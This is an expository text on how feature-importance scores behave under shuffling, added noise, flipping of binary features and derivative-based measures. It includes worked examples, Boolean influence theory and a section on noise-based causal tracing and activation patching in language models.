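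Some uses of permutation importance meet the condition of perfect prediction. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) measures how much each decision in a data analysis affects the result, and considers a model that exactly reproduces the result of every combination of decisions. For such a model, permutation importance reduces to the paper's own scores, which are Sobol' indices before division by total variance.

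For ordinary data, a weaker condition is enough. The model must give the true average outcome for every combination of features, but individual outcomes may scatter around that average. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) proves the factor of two for conditional redrawing under this condition. The same reasoning works for shuffling. If the errors average zero at every combination, they are uncorrelated with how far the predictions move, so the second part of the score is again zero. A trained model only approximates this condition. The further its predictions are from the true averages, the less its scores reflect the variance of the real outcome, though they still correctly describe how its own loss responds to shuffling.

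### Choosing the loss

All these results are for squared error. With absolute error, the loss in the four-row example is still 1 before shuffling, because every prediction is off by exactly 1. The same shuffles raise it to 2.75 on average, so the difference is 1.75 instead of 10 and the ratio is 2.75 instead of 11. Squared error gives larger values because it puts much more weight on the few rows where a shuffled value produces a very bad prediction. A report that a model "relies on x by a factor of 11" is incomplete without the name of the loss.

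Changing the loss can also change which features stand out from the noise. In scikit-learn's diabetes example, the features that stand out under R² are, in order, a blood measurement called s5, body mass index, blood pressure and sex. Mean squared error must give the same order, because the drop in R² is the rise in mean squared error divided by the variance of the outcome. The mean squared error scores are about 1,014, 873, 439 and 277. Under mean absolute percentage error, which measures each error relative to the size of the outcome, the first three features keep their order but sex no longer stands out.

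Scikit-learn's documentation warns that the choice of loss can be critical in classification when one class is rare. Suppose 6 percent of the bank's applicants have an earlier default, and f gives them a default probability of 0.30 and everyone else 0.02. With a cutoff of 0.5, the yes/no answer is always "will repay". Shuffling the earlier-default flag never changes that answer, so the flag's importance under misclassification loss is exactly zero. Under squared error, if the probabilities are accurate, shuffling raises the loss from 0.031 to 0.040, a ratio of about 1.3. The squared-error result is more useful to a bank that sets interest rates by risk, while the misclassification result is right for one that acts only on the yes/no answers. It seems best to use the loss that reflects how people will use the predictions, and to be wary of misclassification loss when nearly all the answers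 are the same.

### Training rows or held-out rows

The choice of rows matters most when a model has overfitted, meaning that it has learned random patterns in its training data. As an extreme example, suppose the outcome is a coin toss and the only feature is an application number. The model memorizes the training rows and predicts the outcome of the training applicant with the nearest number. It makes no mistakes on the training rows. Shuffling the numbers makes it return some other applicant's outcome, which is wrong about half the time, so the score is about 0.5 under misclassification loss. (The ratio is infinite because the original loss is zero.) On held-out rows, the model is wrong half the time both before and after shuffling, so the expected score is 0.

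Both scores are correct. The model depends entirely on the application number, which does nothing for its accuracy on new people. In *PFI*, Dankers says roughly that training rows show what the model has learned to use, and held-out rows show what helps it predict unseen cases. Shuffling the application number changes about half of this model's predictions even though the held-out score is zero. An auditor therefore can't use a held-out score of zero to rule out that a model uses a forbidden feature.

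Dankers also tried a less extreme case, using gradient boosting, which adds up many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. The simulated outcome depended on four independent features with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4. For a well-tuned model, the ratios ran from about 1 to 2.4 on test rows and from 1.1 to 4 on training rows. When Dankers made the model overfit on purpose, the training ratios spread much wider, but the test ratios hardly changed and the order of the four features stayed the same throughout. All four features were informative, however, and a useless feature can also rank at the top, as the application number did.

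Fisher and colleagues defend scoring on the training rows when the analyst chooses f from a sufficiently restricted class of models and has enough rows. They prove that, under these conditions, the reliance measured on the training rows is close to the true value for every model in the class at once. This supports using the training rows for a linear model with a few features and thousands of rows, but gives little assurance for a model flexible enough to memorize its data. Held-out rows are the safer default when the question is about accuracy, and both scores are quick to compute. According to the scikit-learn documentation, a feature that matters on the training rows but not on the held-out ones may be a source of overfitting.

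Held-out scores for useless features are rarely exactly zero, and many are slightly negative. In a linear model, the two parts of the score combine to give 2βb Var(x) on any set of rows, where β is the model's coefficient and b is the slope that best fits those rows after subtracting the other features' contributions from the outcome. For a useless feature, β reflects chance patterns in the training rows, and b reflects chance patterns in the held-out rows. These patterns are unrelated, so β and b are both small and have opposite signs about half the time. With β = 0.10, b = −0.04 and a variance of 1, the score is −0.008. On the training rows, least squares makes β and b equal, so the expected score can't be negative, and useless features look slightly useful.

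A small negative score, like a small positive one, therefore means that the feature made no detectable difference to accuracy on those rows. A large negative score is more serious because it requires a sizeable coefficient and slope with opposite signs. The model may have learned a relationship backwards, as f = 6 − 2x did, or the relationship may have reversed between the training data and the new rows.

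## What does adding noise to a continuous feature measure?

Adding noise shifts each row's value by a random amount instead of replacing it with another row's value, as shuffling does. An applicant's income of 42,000 might become 45,100 or 37,600. The noisy column still contains a rough version of each income, so how much the loss rises depends on how much noise the analyst adds.

Writers don't always distinguish adding noise to a feature from shuffling it. Breiman, for example, described a shuffled feature as "noised up". Merrick's *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance* replaces each value with a random draw from the feature's marginal distribution, which makes the new value independent of the outcome and so useless for predicting it. Adding noise only weakens the feature's correlation with its original values. If the feature has standard deviation σ and the independent noise has standard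 deviation s, the correlation between the noisy and original columns is σ/√(σ² + s²). With s = σ, the correlation is still 0.71, and the column's spread has grown by 41 percent. Lowering the correlation to 0.1 requires noise with s about 10σ, which would push most values outside their original range. Shuffling removes the correlation and leaves the spread unchanged, which no amount of added noise can do.

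### Small noise and average slopes

For small noise and a smooth f, we can work out the score under squared loss. Write the noisy value as x + sε, where ε is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of everything else in the row. Let m be the slope of f at that row, meaning how fast the prediction changes with this feature when the others stay fixed, and let c be the curvature, meaning how fast the slope itself changes. Then

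f(x + sε) ≈ f(x) + sεm + ½s²ε²c.

Subtract this from the outcome y, square it, and average over ε. Terms with a single ε average to zero, and ε² averages to 1. Ignoring powers of s above the second, the increase in loss is

score ≈ s² × average of m² − s² × average of (y − f)c.

The slope term, s² × average of m², measures how far the noise moves the predictions. The curvature term depends on the model's errors and, like the corresponding term for shuffling, is zero if f gives the true average outcome for every combination of features. The score then equals the slope term, which is the noise variance times the average squared slope.

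Linear models have no curvature, so the curvature term is also zero for them, however well they predict. Their score is exactly β²s², where β is the feature's coefficient. For the model f = 2x from the four-row example, noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises the expected loss from 1 to 5, while shuffling raised it to 11. The same noise raises the expected loss of the backward model, f = 6 − 2x, from 21 to 25. The noise score is therefore 4 for both models, whereas shuffling revealed the backward model's error by lowering its loss to 11.

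Held-out rows therefore give less protection with noise than with shuffling. A useless feature with a chance coefficient of 0.10 has an expected noise score of 0.01 at s = 1 on any set of rows, whereas its shuffling score on held-out rows could be slightly negative. For a linear model, the noise score measures how strongly the model responds to the feature, not whether that response improves the predictions.

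Curved models differ because noise also smooths their predictions on average, lowering peaks and raising troughs. If the peaks come from overfitting, this smoothing reduces error. Suppose the true average outcome is 0 everywhere but the model predicts sin(x), with x spread evenly over whole cycles. Adding noise changes the predictions, but the score is exactly zero because the slope and curvature terms cancel.

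Christopher Bishop used the same expansion in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995) to study adding noise to a neural network's inputs during training, which makes the network less prone to overfitting. He showed that, for small noise, this is equivalent to adding a penalty on squared slopes to the training loss. The penalty is the slope term of our score, summed over the features, so a network trained this way will tend to have lower noise scores than one trained without noise, even if both use the same information.

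### Derivative-based sensitivity measures

Engineers who study computer simulations use the average squared slope as a measure in its own right. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) surveys this work, which grew out of a screening method by Morris. Morris's method moves one input at a time by a fixed step and divides the change in the output by the step size. The steps are large, so the method can miss effects that occur over shorter distances. Derivative-based measures use very small steps or exact derivatives, at points across the whole range of the inputs.

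Sobol' and Kucherenko proved in 2009 that, when features are independent, the total index of a normally distributed feature (before division by the outcome's variance) is at most σ² times its average squared slope. For a perfect predictor under squared loss, the shuffling score is twice the total index, so it is at most 2σ² times the average squared slope. A linear model reaches this limit. If f is smooth and the average squared slope is close to zero, an analyst can safely expect a low shuffling score too.

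However, a feature with a steep average slope can have a low shuffling score. For example, suppose f = 0.1 sin(50x₁) + x₂, where both features are independent and standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The sine term oscillates rapidly, so the average squared slope is about 12.5 for x₁, against 1 for x₂. But changing x₁ never moves the prediction by more than 0.2, so its shuffling score is only 0.01, against 2 for x₂. Kucherenko and Iooss warn that the two rankings can be very different for highly non-linear models. They also apply a version of the bound for uniformly distributed features to a standard test function with eight inputs. The bound ranked the inputs correctly, but its limit for the top input was 3.83, although the index is a share of variance and can't exceed 1. *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices* (Kucherenko and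 Song, 2016) adds lower bounds, which narrow the possible range.

The main attraction of derivatives is speed. For models that support automatic differentiation, such as neural networks, a single backward calculation gives the slopes for all features. According to Kucherenko and Iooss, this takes at most four to six times as much computation as one prediction, however many features there are. Noise injection requires a new set of predictions for each feature.

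The *NeuralSens* package also summarizes the slopes by their mean, their standard deviation and the square root of the average squared slope. A mean near zero with a large standard deviation indicates that the feature raises some predictions and lowers others, which a noise score can't show.

This slope-based analysis fails for decision trees and forests. Their predictions are flat between split points and jump at them, so the slope is zero almost everywhere, even for a feature that determines the outcome. Sobol' and Kucherenko's bound doesn't apply because it requires a differentiable f. Noise injection still works because some noisy values cross a split point, but its score no longer grows with s².

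### How noise size can reverse a ranking

A model that combines a jump with a slope shows how much this matters. Let

f = 1[x₁ > 0] + 0.6x₂,

where 1[x₁ > 0] equals 1 when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. Both features are independent and standard normal, and y = f, so the model makes no errors before we disturb anything.

Adding noise to x₁ changes the prediction only when it changes the sign of x₁, and each such change produces a squared error of 1. The score is therefore the probability of a sign change. For two normal variables with mean 0 and correlation ρ, the probability of opposite signs is arccos(ρ)/π. Here ρ = 1/√(1 + s²), so the score is arctan(s)/π. The score of x₂ is 0.6²s² = 0.36s², by the formula for linear models.

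| Disturbance | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, s = 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.0036 |
| Noise, s = 0.5 | 0.148 | 0.090 |
| Noise, s = 1 | 0.250 | 0.360 |
| Noise, s = 2 | 0.352 | 1.440 |
| Shuffling | 0.500 | 0.720 |

At s = 0.1, x₁ looks nine times as important as x₂. The order reverses at about s = 0.75, and at s = 2, x₂ looks four times as important as x₁. Both scores are exact, and the model and data stay the same throughout. Small noise affects the score of x₁ more because it can flip the sign of x₁ in rows near zero, while it barely changes the prediction from x₂. Large noise can at most randomize the sign of x₁, so that score levels off at 0.5. The score of x₂ has no upper limit because larger noise creates more extreme values, and a linear model gives more extreme predictions for them.

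A feature ranking from noise injection is incomplete without the noise size. If one feature acts through a threshold and another through a gradual trend, their order may depend on the noise size, and it isn't clear that either order is right.

### Choosing the noise

Noise of the same absolute size is not comparable across features in different units. Noise of size 1 is large for age in years but negligible for yearly income in euros. *NeuralSens* gives the same warning about slopes, which depend on units unless the analyst first normalizes the inputs.

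The usual remedy is to set s to a fixed fraction of each feature's standard deviation, such as 0.1σ or 0.5σ. For small noise and an accurate model, the score is then proportional to σ² times the average squared slope, a product that doesn't depend on the feature's units. Borgonovo and colleagues use the same scaling in one of their proposed indices. It averages squared slopes over short steps, multiplies by the feature's variance and divides by the outcome's variance.

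Standard deviation can be a misleading scale for noise when a column has outliers. Suppose 999 applicants have incomes spread evenly between 20,000 and 60,000, and one earns a million. That one applicant raises the standard deviation from 11,500 to about 32,000. Scaling by the full range is much worse, since Franceschini and colleagues' noise of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 would shift these incomes by as much as 294,000 in either direction. For skewed features, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, here about 20,000, is a safer scale. An analyst could also add the noise to the logarithm of income, which would keep every income positive and make the errors proportional to income.

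When the noise is very small, random error can be large relative to the score. In the expansion above, the terms with a single ε average to zero over many draws, but they don't cancel exactly in one data set. The error they leave shrinks in proportion to s, while the score shrinks in proportion to s². With 1,000 rows, a slope of 1 and model errors with a standard deviation of 1, noise of s = 0.1 gives an expected score of 0.01, and a single draw would typically miss this by about 0.006. Running each row twice, once with +ε and once with −ε, removes this error completely for a linear model and almost completely for a smooth one.

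It seems best to compute the score at several noise sizes, perhaps from 0.05σ to 2σ, and plot the results. If the curves for two features never cross, their order doesn't depend on s within that range. The shape of a curve at small s also helps show whether a feature acts smoothly or through a jump, since doubling the noise roughly quadruples the score in the first case and doubles it in the second.

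*NoisyCoconut* (2026) plots accuracy against noise level for language models, although it adds the noise to their internal states rather than to input features. Accuracy stayed nearly flat at low noise, fell steeply, and then levelled off near random guessing. Comparing noise levels only within one flat part of such a curve would suggest that the amount of noise hardly matters.

### Sensitivity to measurement error

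The most natural way to read a noise score is as an estimate of how much worse the predictions would become if someone measured the feature less precisely and kept using the same model. Suppose a hospital trains a model on blood pressures taken in a clinic and then lets patients use home monitors, which add random errors with a standard deviation of 5 units. The noise score for blood pressure at s = 5 is the expected rise in loss from this change.

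Under this reading, the noise added to each feature should match the error its own instrument is likely to make, rather than a fixed fraction of the feature's spread. Age taken from a birth certificate has almost no error, so its score would be close to zero even if the model relied on it more than on any other feature. The scores are therefore a guide to which features need careful measurement, but they don't rank features by how much the model uses them.

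The forecast assumes that the errors are random, average to zero, and have no relation to anything else in the row. If home monitors all read 5 units too high, the analyst would need to add 5 to every value instead of adding random noise. Loan applicants who overstate their incomes violate the assumption more seriously if those most likely to default exaggerate the most.

The forecast also assumes that nobody retrains the model. A model refitted to the noisier values would rely on them less. In the simplest case, with one feature and an outcome exactly proportional to it, adding noise with the same variance σ² as the feature raises the old model's loss by β²σ². The best new model halves the coefficient, and its loss is half as high. A noise score is therefore a poor estimate of how much information a noisier instrument loses. It also doesn't show how much a better instrument would help, because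 the model has already adapted to the errors in its training data.

### Noise inside language models

Researchers have also applied this operation to language models and studied it unusually closely there. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Its layers then update these lists in sequence to predict the next token. Because embeddings are continuous, researchers can add noise to them, although no typed text would produce the resulting values.

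Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, did this to find where a model called GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Given a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should continue with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, has three runs:

1. Run the prompt normally and save all the internal states.
2. Add Gaussian noise (normally distributed random numbers) to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and record how far the probability of "Seattle" falls.
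3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one internal state to its saved value, and record how much of the probability returns.

The second run is ordinary noise injection, measured by the fall in probability instead of the rise in loss. Across 1,000 facts the model got right, the noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. The third run measures the importance of a location inside the model instead of an input. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle layers retrieve facts as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

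They set the noise to three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, so about 90 percent of the variance in each noisy number came from the noise. With noise of only one standard deviation, the probability hardly fell, so there was almost nothing for the third run to recover. They found similar patterns with some other kinds of strong noise. But these tests didn't compare adding noise with replacing the subject with another real one.

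Zhang and Nanda (2023) made that comparison in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. As the alternative to adding noise, they replaced "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", so that the altered prompt was still ordinary text with its own right answer. This is closer to shuffling, because the new value is a real one. They tested 145 pairs of prompts on GPT-2 XL, restoring several neighbouring layers at a time. Noise produced a clear peak in the middle layers, two to five times as high as the peak from swapping, which was hardly noticeable. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, swapping gave peaks up to four times as sharp as those from noise.

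Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms as well as removing information. They examined prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". Components called name mover heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and on normal prompts they put an average of 0.58 of their attention on that name. Swapping a name in the prompt reversed the two names' roles but preserved this pattern. Noise split the attention almost evenly between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring a set of earlier components fully repaired the output after a swap but only about half repaired it after noise.

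They called this evidence tentative and did not claim that the results from noise were illusory. Part of the gap may also arise because the methods measure different things. Swapping one landmark for another preserves the fact that the subject is a landmark, while strong noise can erase that too. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden reveals the components that distinguish between the two leaders, but not those that recognize political leaders in general. They prefer such paired prompts because the experimenter controls what changes. They also note that results from Gaussian noise are highly sensitive to the amount added. With slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can recover the right answer.

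The objection to noise is weaker for ordinary tabular data, because an income of 42,000 plus a small error is still a plausible income, while a word embedding plus strong noise corresponds to no word. How far the noise moves a row from the data also depends on the row's other features.

Recent work on language models mostly uses realistic replacements, but some papers still add noise. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) rejects noise because it produces inputs unlike those the model normally handles, and uses averages or values from related tokens instead. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) swaps single words. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) adds noise of three standard deviations. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does the same, measuring the standard deviation separately for each model. Zhang and Nanda allow for noise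 when no suitable replacement exists, for instance because the two names have different numbers of tokens.

Even with realistic inputs, copying a state from one run into another can create an unnatural combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that several common interventions push internal states outside their usual distribution. Some shifts are harmless because they don't affect later layers' computations. Others activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use, and can appear to confirm a false explanation. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) therefore measures how far each altered state lies from those in normal runs and flags large effects from distant states. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends further checks, such as testing new prompts and restoring unrelated states,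 which should have no effect.

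## How are binary features disturbed, and can their scores be compared with those of continuous features?

Adding random noise to a binary feature produces values other than 0 and 1. For example, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 might turn a 1 into 1.34 or 0.62. The training data contains no such values, so the model's predictions for them depend on how it happens to interpolate or extrapolate from 0 and 1.

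As a result, two models that make the same prediction for every possible row can get different noise scores. Let x be a binary feature that equals 1 in half of the rows, and let the outcome equal x. The models f = x and f = x² both predict perfectly, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Under squared error, noise of size 0.5 gives the first model a score of 0.25 and the second a score of 0.69, because the noise moves x to values that no real row can have, where the models disagree.

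The problem is harder to notice with a decision tree. A tree that splits the flag at 0.5 changes its prediction only when the noise moves the flag's value across that threshold, which happens in 2 percent of rows for noise of size 0.25, 16 percent for 0.5 and 31 percent for 1. The noise is in effect flipping the flag at a rate the analyst didn't choose, so it is simpler to flip the flag directly at a chosen rate.

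### Flipping and shuffling

An analyst can flip a binary feature in every row, flip it in a random share q of the rows, or shuffle it. Shuffling also flips some of the values, because any value that changes must become its opposite. If a share p of the rows contain a 1, a given row changes from 1 to 0 with probability p(1 − p) and from 0 to 1 with the same probability, so shuffling flips a share 2p(1 − p) of the rows on average.

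| Prevalence | Rows that shuffling changes | Prevalence after flipping every row | Prevalence after flipping a random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 90% | 18% |
| 1% | 1.98% | 99% | 10.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.9% | 10.1% |

If 10 of 1,000 applicants have a flag, a shuffle usually moves it from those ten to ten others. The other 980 rows are unchanged and add nothing to the score, so a rare flag can score low even when the model relies on it heavily. For example, the bank's f predicted a default probability fifteen times as high for the 6 percent of applicants with an earlier default as for everyone else, yet shuffling that flag raised the squared error only from 0.031 to 0.040. Flipping it in every row would raise the error to 0.109.

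The two operations also weigh the rows differently. Let D₁ be the average rise in loss when we flip the flag in rows where it is 1, and D₀ the average rise when we flip it in rows where it is 0. For any model and any loss, the expected scores are

- flipping every row: pD₁ + (1 − p)D₀
- flipping a random share q: q × (pD₁ + (1 − p)D₀)
- shuffling: p(1 − p)(D₁ + D₀).

Shuffling gives D₁ and D₀ equal weight. A full flip weights them by the number of rows, so for a 1 percent flag it puts 99 percent of the weight on D₀, which measures how much worse the model does when unflagged people are marked as flagged. If the concern is that a hospital's records might omit a rare allergy, D₁ is the relevant number, and a full flip gives it almost no weight. Reporting D₁ and D₀ separately avoids this problem.

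The formulas also make shuffling unnecessary. A binary feature allows only two predictions per row, one with the flag at 0 and one with it at 1, so one extra prediction per row is enough to calculate D₁ and D₀, and from them the exact average over all possible shuffles.

Changing q multiplies every flag's score by the same factor, so it can't reorder the flags, whereas changing the size of the noise can reorder continuous features. Changing q also shifts the prevalence, as the last column of the table shows. Shuffling the flag within a random share of the rows gives a milder disturbance without changing the prevalence.

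### A full flip reverses the information in a column

Flipping every value in a binary column preserves its information, because swapping the 0s and 1s again restores the original. The model still applies the original coding, however, so it treats each value as its opposite.

In the example of the two fair coins, where the outcome follows the exclusive-or rule, shuffling one coin makes 50 percent of a perfect model's predictions wrong, which is no better than guessing. Flipping that coin in every row makes 100 percent of them wrong. Reversing these predictions would make them all correct, so the 100 percent error rate reflects no loss of information.

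Fisher and colleagues require a disturbance to make the feature uninformative about the outcome and to preserve its marginal distribution. A full flip fails the first requirement, and fails the second unless the prevalence is 50 percent. Flipping a random half of the rows removes all the information at any prevalence, but it would raise a flag's prevalence from 1 percent to 50 percent. It meets both requirements only when the prevalence is already 50 percent, because it is then equivalent to redrawing the feature at random. O'Donnell (2021), a textbook on Boolean functions, uses this equivalence to describe an election with misrecorded votes, in which replacing a share of the votes with coin tosses has the same effect as reversing half that share.

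Once the flip probability q passes 0.5, more flipping restores information, but the loss keeps changing at the same rate. A flip score is therefore a poor measure of how much information a feature carries about the outcome. It suits questions about the model's behavior, such as how many loan decisions would change if every applicant's recorded sex were flipped. An auditor can count those changes without knowing who later repaid.

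### The influence of a variable

Mathematicians have studied the same count since the 1980s for Boolean functions, which take a list of bits and return one bit. Ben-Or and Linial (1985), in *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values*, looked for voting schemes that a few unfair players could hardly bias. They needed a measure of each player's power, and used one from game theory. Under its modern name, the influence of variable i on a function f of n bits is

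Inf_i(f) = the share of all 2ⁿ inputs for which flipping bit i changes the output.

*The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions* (Kahn, Kalai and Linial, 1988) defines the influence of a set of bits as the probability that the output is still undecided after the other bits are set at random. For a single bit, this equals the probability that flipping the bit changes the output, because the output is undecided exactly when the remaining bit can change it.

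O'Donnell's textbook gives the influence for several standard functions:

| Function | Influence of each bit | With 3 bits | With 101 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity: 1 if the number of ones is odd | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority: 1 if most bits are 1 | about 0.8/√n | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Or: 1 if any bit is 1 | 2^(1−n) | 0.25 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |

A single vote decides a majority only when the other votes tie, which becomes less likely as the number of voters grows. Flipping any one bit always changes the parity, however many bits there are, and exclusive-or is the parity of two bits. If f predicts perfectly and its inputs are independent fair bits, a feature's full-flip score under misclassification loss equals its influence, and its shuffling score is half of that.

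This theory also limits how thinly a model can spread its dependence across features. For functions that output 0 and 1 equally often, Ben-Or and Linial observed that the average influence is at least 1/n. Kahn and colleagues proved that at least one bit has an influence of at least a constant times (log n)/n. *Every decision tree has an influential variable* (O'Donnell, Saks and colleagues, 2005) proves a stronger result for shallow trees. If such a function can be computed by a decision tree of depth at most d, some bit has an influence of at least 1/d. The theorem holds for any prevalences, provided that the bits are independent and influence is defined by redrawing a bit. For a tree of depth 5 with evenly divided answers, it implies that shuffling some feature must change at least 10 percent of the tree's answers. If the changes are much smaller for every feature, it is worth checking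 for correlated features, too few rows or a programming error.

Mathematicians face the same choice between flipping and redrawing when a bit is not equally likely to be 0 or 1. Banakh and Michno (2026), in *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis*, flip the bit. O'Donnell and colleagues redraw it, which multiplies the influence by 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the bit is 1. If a bit with p = 0.01 determines the output by itself, its influence is 1 under flipping and about 0.04 under redrawing. O'Donnell and colleagues prefer redrawing because it also makes sense for variables with more than two values, which have no single opposite to flip to.

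Low prevalence doesn't always mean a low score, because the score also depends on the prevalence of the other features. Consider a hospital model that raises an alarm if any of ten independent warning flags is 1, where each flag is 1 with probability p. Flipping one flag changes the output only if the other nine are all 0, which has probability (1 − p)⁹. When p = 0.5, this is 0.002, since at least one other flag is nearly always 1. When p = 0.01, it is 0.91. Multiplying by 2p(1 − p), the probability that shuffling changes the flag's value, gives scores of 0.001 for the common flags and 0.018 for the rare ones.

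Banakh and Michno recount a result by Owen that removes this dependence on prevalence. Averaging the flip influence over all prevalences from 0 to 1 gives a Shapley value, which is 1/10 for each of the ten warning flags. However, this average does not measure a flag's influence in any particular population of patients.

### Bits and continuous features on one scale

A model with one feature of each kind shows how far the choice of disturbance affects the comparison. Let the outcome be the sum of a standard normal feature, a fair bit and a 1 percent bit, and let f compute that sum exactly, so that each coefficient is 1. Under squared error, the scores are:

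| Disturbance | Standard normal | Fair bit | 1% bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 2 | 0.5 | 0.0198 |
| Noise of one standard deviation on the normal feature, full flips on the bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The shuffling scores follow from the linear-model formula, 2β² Var(x). They measure how much the average loss across the population would rise if the model received this feature's value from the wrong person. The normal feature scores a hundred times higher than the 1 percent bit because two people drawn at random usually differ in the normal feature but almost never in the bit.

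The scores for noise and flips measure the model's response, namely how much the squared error rises when a value moves by one unit. The bits tie because a flip always moves them by exactly one unit. The normal feature ties with them only because we chose noise of size 1. Noise of size 0.5 would have given it a score of 0.25, and noise of size 2 would have given it 4. The three scores are therefore equal partly because of how much noise we chose to treat as equivalent to one flip.

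Shuffling needs no such decision, and it treats the two kinds of feature consistently. Suppose f uses income only to check whether it is below 12,000, as it is for 1 percent of applicants. Income gets the same shuffling score whether the table stores the amount or just a flag for "below 12,000", because shuffling the amounts shuffles the flags with them. The score is low in both cases because the condition is rare. This supports the statement in scikit-learn's documentation that permutation scores don't share the bias of impurity scores against binary features. Noise and flips are not consistent in this way, because small noise would rarely carry an income across the threshold, while flipping the flag in every row would change every prediction.

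Even so, a shuffling score depends on the population as well as the model. If the bank used the same three-feature model at a branch where half the applicants had the rare flag, that flag's score would be 25 times higher, even though the model would treat each individual the same way.

The choice between flipping and shuffling can also change how features rank on real data. In scikit-learn's diabetes example, the share of variance the model explains falls by 0.056 when sex is shuffled and by 0.088 when blood pressure is shuffled. For a feature with a prevalence of 50 percent, the formulas above make the full-flip score twice the shuffling score. If the sexes are about equally common among the held-out patients, flipping every patient's sex would therefore lower the share by about 0.11, and sex would rank above blood pressure.

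### Gelman's two standard deviations

Statisticians have a similar problem when they compare regression coefficients. They usually divide each continuous feature by its standard deviation, so its coefficient describes a change of one standard deviation, while a binary feature's coefficient describes the change from 0 to 1. Gelman (2007) points out in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations* that these changes differ in size. A binary feature that is 1 half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, so moving from 0 to 1 covers two standard deviations. Gelman therefore divides continuous features by two standard deviations and leaves binary ones as they are. In the three-feature model, the coefficients become 2, 1 and 1.

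Gelman's example regresses party identification on personal characteristics, using data on 989 people from a 1992 American election survey. On the original scales, the coefficient for an indicator of African American respondents was −0.98, and the coefficient for the parents' party identification was 0.49. Two standard deviations of the parents' variable equal 3.4 points, so its rescaled coefficient was 1.66. The indicator's coefficient stayed at −0.98, so the parents' coefficient was now the larger of the two in absolute value.

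Gelman acknowledges that the remedy works less well for rare flags. Two standard deviations are 0.6 for a flag with a prevalence of 10 percent and 0.2 for one with a prevalence of 1 percent, so a change from 0 to 1 is much larger than the two-standard-deviation change used for continuous features. Gelman suggests that the full change might overstate the importance of a feature that applies to a small part of the population. Users of the R function *standardize*, by Gelman and Su, can keep binary features unchanged, center them, or divide them by two standard deviations as well.

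In a linear model, that last option ranks features in the same order as shuffling. Dividing a feature by two standard deviations turns its coefficient into 2σβ, and half the square of that coefficient is the shuffling score, 2β²σ². In the election example, the parents' party identification would score about 1.4 on the training rows and the African American indicator about 0.24, a ratio of nearly six. The coefficients Gelman reports differ by a factor of only 1.7. Squaring accounts for part of the gap between the two ratios, and the indicator's prevalence of roughly 14 percent accounts for the rest.

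Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008), in *A Weakly Informative Default Prior Distribution for Logistic and Other Regression Models*, adopted the same convention, setting the standard deviation of every nonbinary feature to 0.5. Their use of the scale is good evidence that it is practical, but doesn't make it the correct one. Gelman describes it as a reasonable automatic starting point, and repeats an older warning that rescaled coefficients are hard to compare across data sets with different ranges. For nonlinear models, he suggests comparing predictions at one standard deviation below and above a feature's mean. For a roughly symmetric feature, both points lie well within the data, which is an advantage over adding noise of two standard deviations.

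No theorem establishes a single correct way to put binary and continuous features on the same scale. Mathematicians faced the same difficulty when they extended the definition of influence beyond bits. *The influence of variables in product spaces* defines a variable's influence as the probability that changing that variable alone could change the output. If a function outputs 1 when a standard normal feature exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, that feature has an influence of 1, because some value always changes the output, but shuffling it would change only 0.3 percent of outputs. Keller (2011), in *On the influences of variables on boolean functions in product spaces*, notes that different papers have used different definitions and proposes a family of definitions that includes them all.

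An analyst who needs binary and continuous features in one list could shuffle each feature to study accuracy across a population. To study recording errors, the analyst could instead disturb each feature in a way that matches its likely errors. For example, a hospital might remove a diagnosis flag from 10 percent of the patients who have it and add it to 0.5 percent of those who don't. The flag's score is then comparable with a score for blood pressure based on noise that matches its likely errors, because both scores estimate the loss from realistic errors in one column.

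### Categories with several levels

Many models accept only numbers, so analysts often turn a category into several binary columns. A bank might store housing status as three columns (renting, owning outright and having a mortgage), with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. Shuffling only the "renting" column makes every row it changes impossible, because the applicant then has either no housing status or two. If the three categories are equally common, two ninths of applicants end up with none and another two ninths with two.

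The separate scores also depend on arbitrary details of the coding. Regression models usually omit one of the columns, because the other two determine it. Suppose renting raises a prediction by 1 and the other two categories leave it unchanged. If the bank omits "owning", the renting column has a coefficient of 1 and a score of 0.44, and the mortgage column scores 0. If it omits "renting" instead, the other two columns each have a coefficient of −1 and a score of 0.44. Both versions make the same prediction for every possible applicant, but a mortgage appears irrelevant in the first and as important as owning in the second.

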